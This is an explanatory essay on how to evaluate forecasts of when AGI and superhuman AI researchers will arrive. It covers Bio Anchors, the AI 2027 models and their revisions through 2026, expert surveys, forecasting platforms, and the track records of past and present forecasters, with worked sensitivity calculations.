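Kokotajlo's forecasts come partly from a mathematical model, and a reader can check such a model without being able to build one. The reader can first list its inputs and mark each as a measurement or a judgement, then change one input at a time, within a range that informed people would accept, and see how far the date moves. If the input that moves the date most is a guess, the date is only about as good as that guess, however carefully the forecasters worked out the rest.

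### Bio Anchors, a careful model that came out late

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a forecast called Bio Anchors. It estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and when a company could afford that much. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, took about 10²³ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nobody knew how many an AGI would need, so Cotra made several guesses based on biological quantities, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. She then projected how fast spending would grow, computation would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. Her median date for AGI was around 2050.

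Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these inputs with what happened, using a 2025 report card by John Crox. (The blog's author, Scott Alexander, is a co-author of *AI 2027*.) Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation. She left out the growing length of training runs, which made her forecast somewhat too late. Her big mistake was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's data show their efficiency tripling each year.

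A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters:

years to wait = log(FLOPs needed ÷ FLOPs available now) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Suppose an AGI needs 10³⁵ FLOPs with 2020 algorithms, a trillion times as many as GPT-3, and compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Crox reports. The target is made up and growth never slows in this example, so the dates are earlier than Cotra's.

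| Input changed | Wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None (algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year) | 17.9 years | 2037 |
| AGI needs 1,000 times less computation | 13.4 years | 2033 |
| Compute grows only 2.5-fold a year | 23.4 years | 2043 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 11.6 years | 2031 |

The comparison with brains looks like the weakest part of the model, but a thousandfold error there moves the date less than the error about algorithms does. The error about algorithms is in a growth rate, so it compounds every year, while an error in the brain comparison shifts the target by a fixed factor.

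Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" into this input, algorithmic progress, and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition models. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match an early model called AlexNet fell 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. She used a lower rate for AGI because nobody could yet train such a system and optimise it directly, which she thought would slow progress. But matching AlexNet was easy by then, and later research found much faster progress on hard tasks, where there were more improvements left to find.

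Some readers suspect that Cotra chose her inputs to get a respectable date. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one of them notes that in 2022, when she shortened her timeline to 2040, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So she had other ways to reach an earlier date in 2020. Alexander replies that she had almost no other data on algorithms, and that the forecast would have been much too late even without her downward adjustment. He is right about the adjustment, since using 1.7 instead of 1.3 in the simplified model brings the date forward by only two and a half years. The exchange doesn't show what influenced her other choices.

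Long timelines can also rest on one poorly researched number. AGI could still arrive in 2050, but the model no longer supports that date. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s once it includes newer data on compute and algorithms.

### What goes into the AI 2027 models

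*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with two models of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a slightly higher bar than the later automated coder. One model extended the trend in METR's time horizons until they reached a length the forecasters thought sufficient. The other extended the trend in scores on a research engineering benchmark, then added the estimated time to get from passing the benchmark to doing the job.

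The two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for mistakes and missing factors. *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about four in five possible futures would be slower. Alexander's later forecast, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034.

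In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single one in three stages. The first stage forecasts when the automated coder will arrive. The second forecasts how long AI then takes to match the "research taste" of the best human researcher and so become a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The third simulates what happens once AI does all the research. Progress then speeds up if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Some simulated runs go from SAR to ASI in months, and others stall until the company gets more chips.

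| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time horizons of current models | METR's measurements |
| How quickly horizons double | METR's data, adjusted by judgement |
| Whether the doublings get faster | Judgement |
| The horizon an automated coder needs | Judgement |
| Future growth in chips and staff | Past trends and judgement |
| How much AI speeds up research | Surveys and judgement |
| AI's research taste and how fast it improves | Mostly judgement |

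The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Anyone can change them on its website. Until August 2026, the model also left out the time a company needs to train a new AI before benefiting from better algorithms. Adding this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### The curve that reaches infinity

The most serious technical criticism concerned the shape of the horizon trend. The forecasters gave a lot of weight to a *superexponential* curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite.

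If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and infinitely many of them take 40 months in total (4 ÷ 0.1). The table shows how long AI would then need to reach a horizon of one work-year (2,000 hours).

| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
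| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 67 months | 33 months |
| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |

Starting from one second instead of one hour delays the result by almost four years on the exponential curve, but by only nine months on the superexponential curve. Critics objected in 2025 that the date therefore hardly depended on how capable AI was at the time, the one thing METR had measured. They also thought readers wouldn't realise how much of the early date came from assumed research speed-ups.

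The authors agreed with some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but they kept the superexponential curve as an option. Their argument for it is reasonable, but it shows only that the curve must bend upwards eventually if AI is to beat people at tasks of every length, not that it will do so in the next two years.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had themselves become more critical of the method, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and disagreement about the curve can lead to vastly different dates. Naam adds that the horizon curve in *AI 2027* is far ahead of what agents can do in real work at OpenAI and Google.

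### A forecast with three inputs

For the August update, the authors preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. (An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution.) The formula is:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

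Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The formula is short enough that readers can vary every input themselves.

| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
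| Present uplift is 1.04 instead of 2 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 7 months instead of 5 | February 2029 |
| Uplift needed is 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the result by only four months, even though it sounds like the most speculative input. The present uplift matters far more. Changing it from 1.04 to 4 moves the date by more than two and a half years. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as a rough lower bound, based on METR's February trial, which METR thought had understated the effect. The value of 4 is the average from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. Evidence that the present uplift was between 1.8 and 2.2 would narrow the range of dates to about three months.

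*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also uses a third method, based on the leading AI company's revenue. That revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters guessed how much a company with an automated coder would earn and extended the trend. Kokotajlo's estimates gave almost the same date with all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident, but he had supplied the guesses for all three. In a footnote, the forecasters admit that they might have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

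Different people also got very different dates from the same model. For the automated coder, Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Halstead's ended in 2050 and Lifland's in 2070. These forecasts include personal adjustments to the model's results. Halstead, for instance, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%.

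### Every revision by milestone and author

The table gives medians unless it states a probability. Lifland's figure for the coder in April 2025 is for the slightly stronger superhuman coder.

| Milestone and forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, Kokotajlo | – | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
| Coder, Lifland | 2030 | mid-2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | – |
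| Coder, Halstead | – | – | – | January 2029 | – |
| SAR, Kokotajlo | – | – | – | end of 2028 | 2027 |
| SAR, Lifland | – | – | – | about 2030 | 2027 |
| TED-AI, Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | – | 23% before 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| TED-AI, Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | – | – | 35–65% before 2028 |

The 35–65% range in the November update covers all its authors' estimates. The 23% comes from a question on the AI Futures Project's blog, in which a reader mentioned that Kokotajlo had just lowered it from 25%.

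**The forecast dates moved later during 2025.** In July, Lifland moved his TED-AI median from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers down. The new model in December put coding automation about three to five years later than the old one had. Much of that change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. The forecasters say that such improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. The revision also serves as a sensitivity test, since rebuilding one part of the model moved the date by years.

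News reports overstated how much Kokotajlo's forecast had changed. With Lifland's median settings, the December model gave an automated coder in 2031 and ASI in 2034. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following The Guardian, presented similar dates as a new forecast by Kokotajlo and his co-authors that replaced 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replied that such articles had compared an old most likely year with a new median, and had confused Lifland's settings with Kokotajlo's views. Kokotajlo's own median for TED-AI had moved by two or three years.

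**In April 2026, they moved earlier again.** METR had released its larger test, and new models had stayed on the fast trend. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

We can estimate how much each change mattered by assuming steady exponential growth. Starting from an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, as in the earlier table of horizons, the old inputs give a wait of 68 months. The shorter doubling time alone cuts this to 49 months, and the lower requirement alone cuts it to 59. The doubling time, which has data behind it, therefore had the larger effect, but the lower requirement, which came from a change of mind about one model's abilities, still shortened the wait by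 nine months.

**In August 2026, the forecasters changed their forecast only a little.** They added uplift and revenue to the model and said the new methods made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they revised the forecast much more sharply.

### How the scenario has held up

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By August the estimate was 70–90%, depending on the measures used, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

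An overall pace can hide large differences between the predictions it combines. The blog Second Thoughts points out that in the first grading, AI's research uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The overall 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. In August they acknowledged that China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and that their biggest error was about how much public attention AI would get.

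Uplift matters more to a self-improving loop than any other prediction in the scenario, and its grade has reversed. In November the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Part of the reversal probably reflects real progress, since the models of late 2026 are much better than those of 2025. But the forecasters had also lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point, and they have had to rely on surveys and on METR's estimate for one company. The grade can therefore change a lot without an equally large change in AI.

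### What changed in November

The forecasters updated in November mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) puts the change in Anthropic's index at about 29 points a year, up from 15. The forecasters attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

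An event with a 4% chance does sometimes happen. But when one happens, it is also good evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose someone had been 80% confident in Kokotajlo's August model, and thought that if it was wrong, the chance of such a speed-up was 40%. After seeing the speed-up, they should be only about 29% confident in the model:

(0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.29

This calculation assumes METR's estimate is correct. If the true speed-up was closer to 1.3, the model may have been roughly right and the forecasters may have overreacted.

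Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. They used several simple extrapolations as well as the old model to get new dates.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research continues on trend | late 2027 |
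| Each point on the Epoch index adds ever more uplift | July or December 2027 |
| The old model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

February 2027 is the least reliable of these dates. The forecasters got it by throwing out every simulated run that didn't match METR's figure. Fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's August runs had reached that speed-up, so the remaining runs rely on combinations of inputs that he had considered unlikely. If the model was wrong because it lacks some important factor, the remaining runs lack it too. The date also becomes later if the runs must match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

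The simple extrapolations don't allow for further acceleration as AI takes over more research, so their dates could be too late. But several depend on data that may exaggerate AI's contribution, such as employees' reports of their own productivity. They also mostly use data from the same company, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Even if the method is sound, a central estimate of December 2027 gives only about an even chance that a SAR arrives before 2028.

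### What the swings show

The forecasters moved their dates later when progress disappointed them and earlier when it picked up, so they weren't just defending 2027. Zvi thinks that they, and others who changed their minds in November, should have made many of these updates months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their internal work was going. If he is right, part of the November jump was a delayed response to old evidence.

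But the swings also came from choices that the data didn't settle, such as the shape of the horizon curve and how much AI speeds up research before it can do the work alone. The wide intervals in August reflected this. Lifland's middle 80% for the automated coder already included the second half of 2027, so his later move was consistent with what he had said. A forecaster with an interval that wide can reasonably change their median by years, but has no good reason to be confident of a particular year.

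The November forecast discloses more of its uncertainty than a headline about 2027 suggests, with published methods and a range for TED-AI. It supports the claim that a SAR could arrive in 2027, and anyone who accepts METR's estimate has a decent case for saying that one probably will. It falls well short of showing that one will, because a speed-up near the bottom of METR's range would force the forecasters to undo much of the November revision.

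## Read the surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the views of a handful of people. Most forecasts that combine the views of hundreds or thousands of people give later dates. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveys published AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, and Metaculus collects forecasts from anyone who signs up.

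| | AI Impacts | Forecasting Research Institute | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Machines beat people at every task | AGI | "First general AI system" |
| Latest available answers | December 2024 | April–May 2026 | October 2026 |
| 50% date | 2042 | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | November 2030 |

None of these dates is for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The dates are for different events and come from different methods of combining many answers into one year.

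### How AI Impacts gets a single year

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. For that round it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 replied, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

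Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists about their field. In 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is reassuring but can't show whether those who replied think like their colleagues who didn't.

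The main question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Some respondents give the years in which they expect the probability of this to reach certain levels, and others give the probability that it will happen within certain numbers of years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

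The dates drawn from a survey can depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the answers. Suppose a researcher gives an event a 10% chance of happening within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. She hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, so that date has to come from the fitted curve. A curve that assumes the event is equally likely in every year until it happens matches all three answers to within a percentage point and reaches 50% after 64 years. A log-normal curve, which has a longer tail, matches them just as well but reaches 50% after 73 years. The first curve reaches 90% after 213 years and the second after 529.

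An average forecast doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave, on average, a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. Every researcher could have given it a 10% chance, or one in ten could have been certain of it while the rest ruled it out. The median answer would be 10% in the first case and zero in the second.

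*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines these choices and suggests reporting a range instead of one year: a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual headline from the same survey is a 50% chance by 2047, which suggests a much earlier arrival.

### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts asked other respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable. The two groups' answers were decades apart, even though an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job.

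| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that individuals contradicted themselves. According to Portfolio, the researchers aren't sure why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. People asked about tasks may picture something like a benchmark, while people asked about occupations may picture the job hardest to automate.

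The same survey gives both 2042 and 2098, depending on how the question is worded, so people can quote whichever date suits them. Rewording the question moved the date by 56 years, while all the changes in AI between 2016 and 2024 moved the date for every task by 19 years, from 2061 to 2042.

The 2042 date also comes from answers that researchers gave two months before even Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. In the same survey, according to Todd, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann Hypothesis, in November 2026. Proof suits AI unusually well, so this 28-year error doesn't mean the 2042 date is equally wrong. But the survey predates the progress of 2025 and 2026, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think now.

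### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AGI was before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, in which year they expected it.

More precisely, it asked when most panelists would *agree* that a commercially available AGI existed. An AGI that a company used only internally wouldn't count. The panel might also take years to agree that a system already on sale was an AGI.

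Multiplying the conditional chances by the median expert's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 gives the overall ones.

| Arrival by | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (50 ÷ 80). That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

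These medians hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. For example, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

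The panel's short-term forecasts have mostly been too slow. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. For example, when the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implies a doubling time of 216 days, almost exactly METR's average for 2019–2025, although METR had reported in January that recent growth was faster. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

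The median expert also didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, and superforecasters gave 2028. Starting from 3 hours 6 minutes, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even at the old doubling time of 212 days.

Todd, himself a panelist, found similar errors elsewhere. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 23% by the end of 2026, which was well above the panel's average. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

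An expert who underestimated progress on benchmarks may still be right about when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 because of work that no benchmark covers has no reason to change that date when scores rise faster than expected. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But an expert whose date assumed that AI would keep improving at the old pace should now give an earlier one.

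In an earlier round of the panel's survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would later say that a scenario had come true, then reported the answers as the probability of that scenario. The blogger titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will call it "rapid" should answer 30%, but may see almost no chance that most panelists will call it rapid. After the criticism, the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because it asks directly for a probability.

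### Metaculus through 2025 and 2026

Metaculus updates its forecasts continuously, so they show changes that a yearly survey would miss. The table gives the median for each of its two AGI questions, with the middle half of the forecast in brackets. "Weakly general AI" is the easier milestone.

| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
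| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | – |
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | – |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The October 2026 values don't include any reaction to METR's report on Anthropic, which came out on 5 November.

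In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was April 2030. By that October the forecast date was more than three years later, and over the following year it moved most of the way back. The forecast for weakly general AI has also moved both earlier and later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a date of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. By July 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was May 2027, and by June 2026 it was June 2028.

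A forecast date can move later even as the wait gets shorter. In February 2025, the median forecast date for the first general AI system was 61 months away. By October 2026, that date had moved seven months later but was only about 48 months away. Someone could use these numbers to say that timelines had lengthened or that they had shortened.

Metaculus's scoring gives people a reason to update their forecasts, but they may get no feedback on a question about AGI for years. The site's professional forecasters are also more accurate than its crowd. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a comparison in which the best AI models of May 2026 were approaching the crowd's accuracy but were still far behind the professionals.

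Some crowd forecasts are odd. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by 23 September, more than a month earlier. Some may have thought that a system had already qualified without confirmation, or may not have updated old forecasts.

The site's forecasts for separate questions don't fit together well either. A smaller group of 357 forecasters gave a median of 28 months from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's median date for the first general AI system. Adding medians isn't strictly valid, but one person who answered all three questions carefully would probably notice the tension, which can go unnoticed when each median combines many people's answers.

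### Two common conclusions

**"Experts agree that it is far off."** The median dates for AGI in the table at the start of this section are all later than 2027, and Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the experts disagree with one another, and some give early dates a substantial chance. The 10% chance by 2027 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was for machines that beat people at *every* task, a much higher bar than SAR.

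Other groups of researchers give much earlier dates when the definition is looser. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, which defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% said it needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 17% must have said both that AGI was here or at most five years away and that it needed a breakthrough. The poll is small, and some respondents may have interpreted the questions differently, so the exact shares don't mean much. But the poll is hard to reconcile with a consensus that AGI is far off.

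AI Impacts' dates have become earlier, especially between 2022 and 2023, but the change looks smaller over a longer period. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reposted a survey from more than a decade ago in which respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. AI Impacts' 2042 date is at the early end of that range. However, the older survey asked about a less demanding milestone, machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, so expectations have risen more than the dates suggest.

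Metaculus forecasts for AGI moved later for much of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 points and the superforecasters' by 0.4. Almost three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. This doesn't measure AGI dates directly, but if most panelists had drastically shortened their timelines, their answers would probably have changed more.

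Forecasts changed most sharply in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts for a SAR to 2027. Mother Jones says the alarm that month came mostly from a small circle of people who worry about AI takeover, though some sceptics partly changed their minds too. Many of these people were reacting to the same METR report, so their revised forecasts aren't independent evidence.

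The same applies to the big surveys. If AI Impacts surveyed ten times as many researchers, it could report their beliefs more precisely, but those beliefs would still come from much the same papers, products and news. These sources show that informed opinion ranges from AGI within a few years to AGI after 2100, but they don't measure how far away AGI is. A SAR in 2027 is well within what some informed people expect, but anyone who is certain of it disagrees with most informed people.

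## Check the forecasters' past predictions and interests

When informed people disagree this much, it makes sense to check who has been right before. To score an old prediction fairly, a reader needs the forecaster's exact words, the date, the milestone, and the stated likelihood.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. The 90% claim has a number and a date, but Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant.

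If he meant everyone's code, he was badly wrong. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40% of all code, but only 20–25% of the code that reached production.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets the prediction more generously and mainly counts code that Anthropic merges into its own codebase. Redwood estimated that AI was writing roughly half of that code after seven months, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Amodei nonetheless told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that he meant "many teams". Redwood expected Anthropic to need nine to 15 months to reach 90%. Even that may have been too early, since Anthropic's figure for May 2026, 14 months after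 the prediction, was only "over 80%".

Amodei therefore missed the date on either interpretation, but he was right about where coding at his company was heading. One technology blogger had expected to laugh at the prediction on its anniversary, but his post, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), concludes that Amodei was wrong only because his remarks were "too facile". It seems fair to call the prediction a partial hit. Even a full hit would have meant less than it seemed to, because some of the extra code may be only 5–20% as valuable as normal code, as Kwa points out.

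A missed prediction is stronger evidence against a forecaster the more confident they were. Redwood takes Amodei's "three to six months" to imply about a 65% chance within six months. On that reading, he gave a 35% chance to what actually happened. A doubter who had said 25% would have given it 75%, about twice as much. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust the doubter about two to one, so the miss is weak evidence against Amodei. If he had said 99%, the ratio would be 75 to one, and the miss would be strong evidence.

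### Predictions from the first decades of AI

Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many early predictions in their original sources. The results are in the last column.

| Prediction | Date given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| I. J. Good, 1959: "a really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Herbert Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
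| I. J. Good, 1962: an intelligence explosion | 1978 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |

Simon's 1960 prediction, which people often date to 1965, is less foolish in context. He was predicting what machines would be technically able to do, and he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face. The technical prediction failed, but his list of hard-to-automate jobs still looks good.

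The most quoted early prediction may be invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a rebuttal. Brad Darrach, who wrote the article, also described a robot doing things it couldn't do and called Alan Turing "Ronald". A fair assessment of Minsky's record would leave out this quotation and use the prediction he published in 1967, which was also too optimistic.

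The field was more divided than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The last group was right, unless the AI systems of 2022 count as human-level. Muehlhauser adds that most early publications gave no view on the pace of progress, and that doubters may have had less reason to write their views down. The surviving record probably makes early researchers look more optimistic than they were.

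Some early doubters did very well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the time wouldn't lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser finds him largely correct for roughly the right reasons. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called neural networks important in the long run but expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two. The librarian Mortimer Taube did worse, arguing in 1961 that computers couldn't translate languages because translation takes intuition.

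In *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put it 16–25 years away, which is soon enough to sound important, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' predictions and like past predictions that had failed.

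AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the comparison with non-experts was a mistake, based on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how people reached a prediction, not whether they were experts. Five people, including Good, were in both groups. Armstrong accepted the error and redid the analysis. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10–25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists and 27% among other AI researchers, so the clustering mostly remained.

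Armstrong and Sotala's other reason for distrusting experts doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. People get good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback on a date decades away. A forecast of 2027 can at least be checked soon.

### Company leaders since 2024

In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive "next year, within two years". It hadn't arrived by April 2026.

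Sam Altman's best-known claim can't be scored because it came with no date or test. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He was more specific in his June 2025 post "The Gentle Singularity", where he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems able to work out new insights and that 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world. Mathematical results from autumn 2026 show that the first prediction was correct. Fortune (2025) reported that some readers accused him of shameless hype.

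Anthropic made the boldest dated claim. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, counts the prediction as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, remote scientific research in most fields, or most remote office work. Redwood gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

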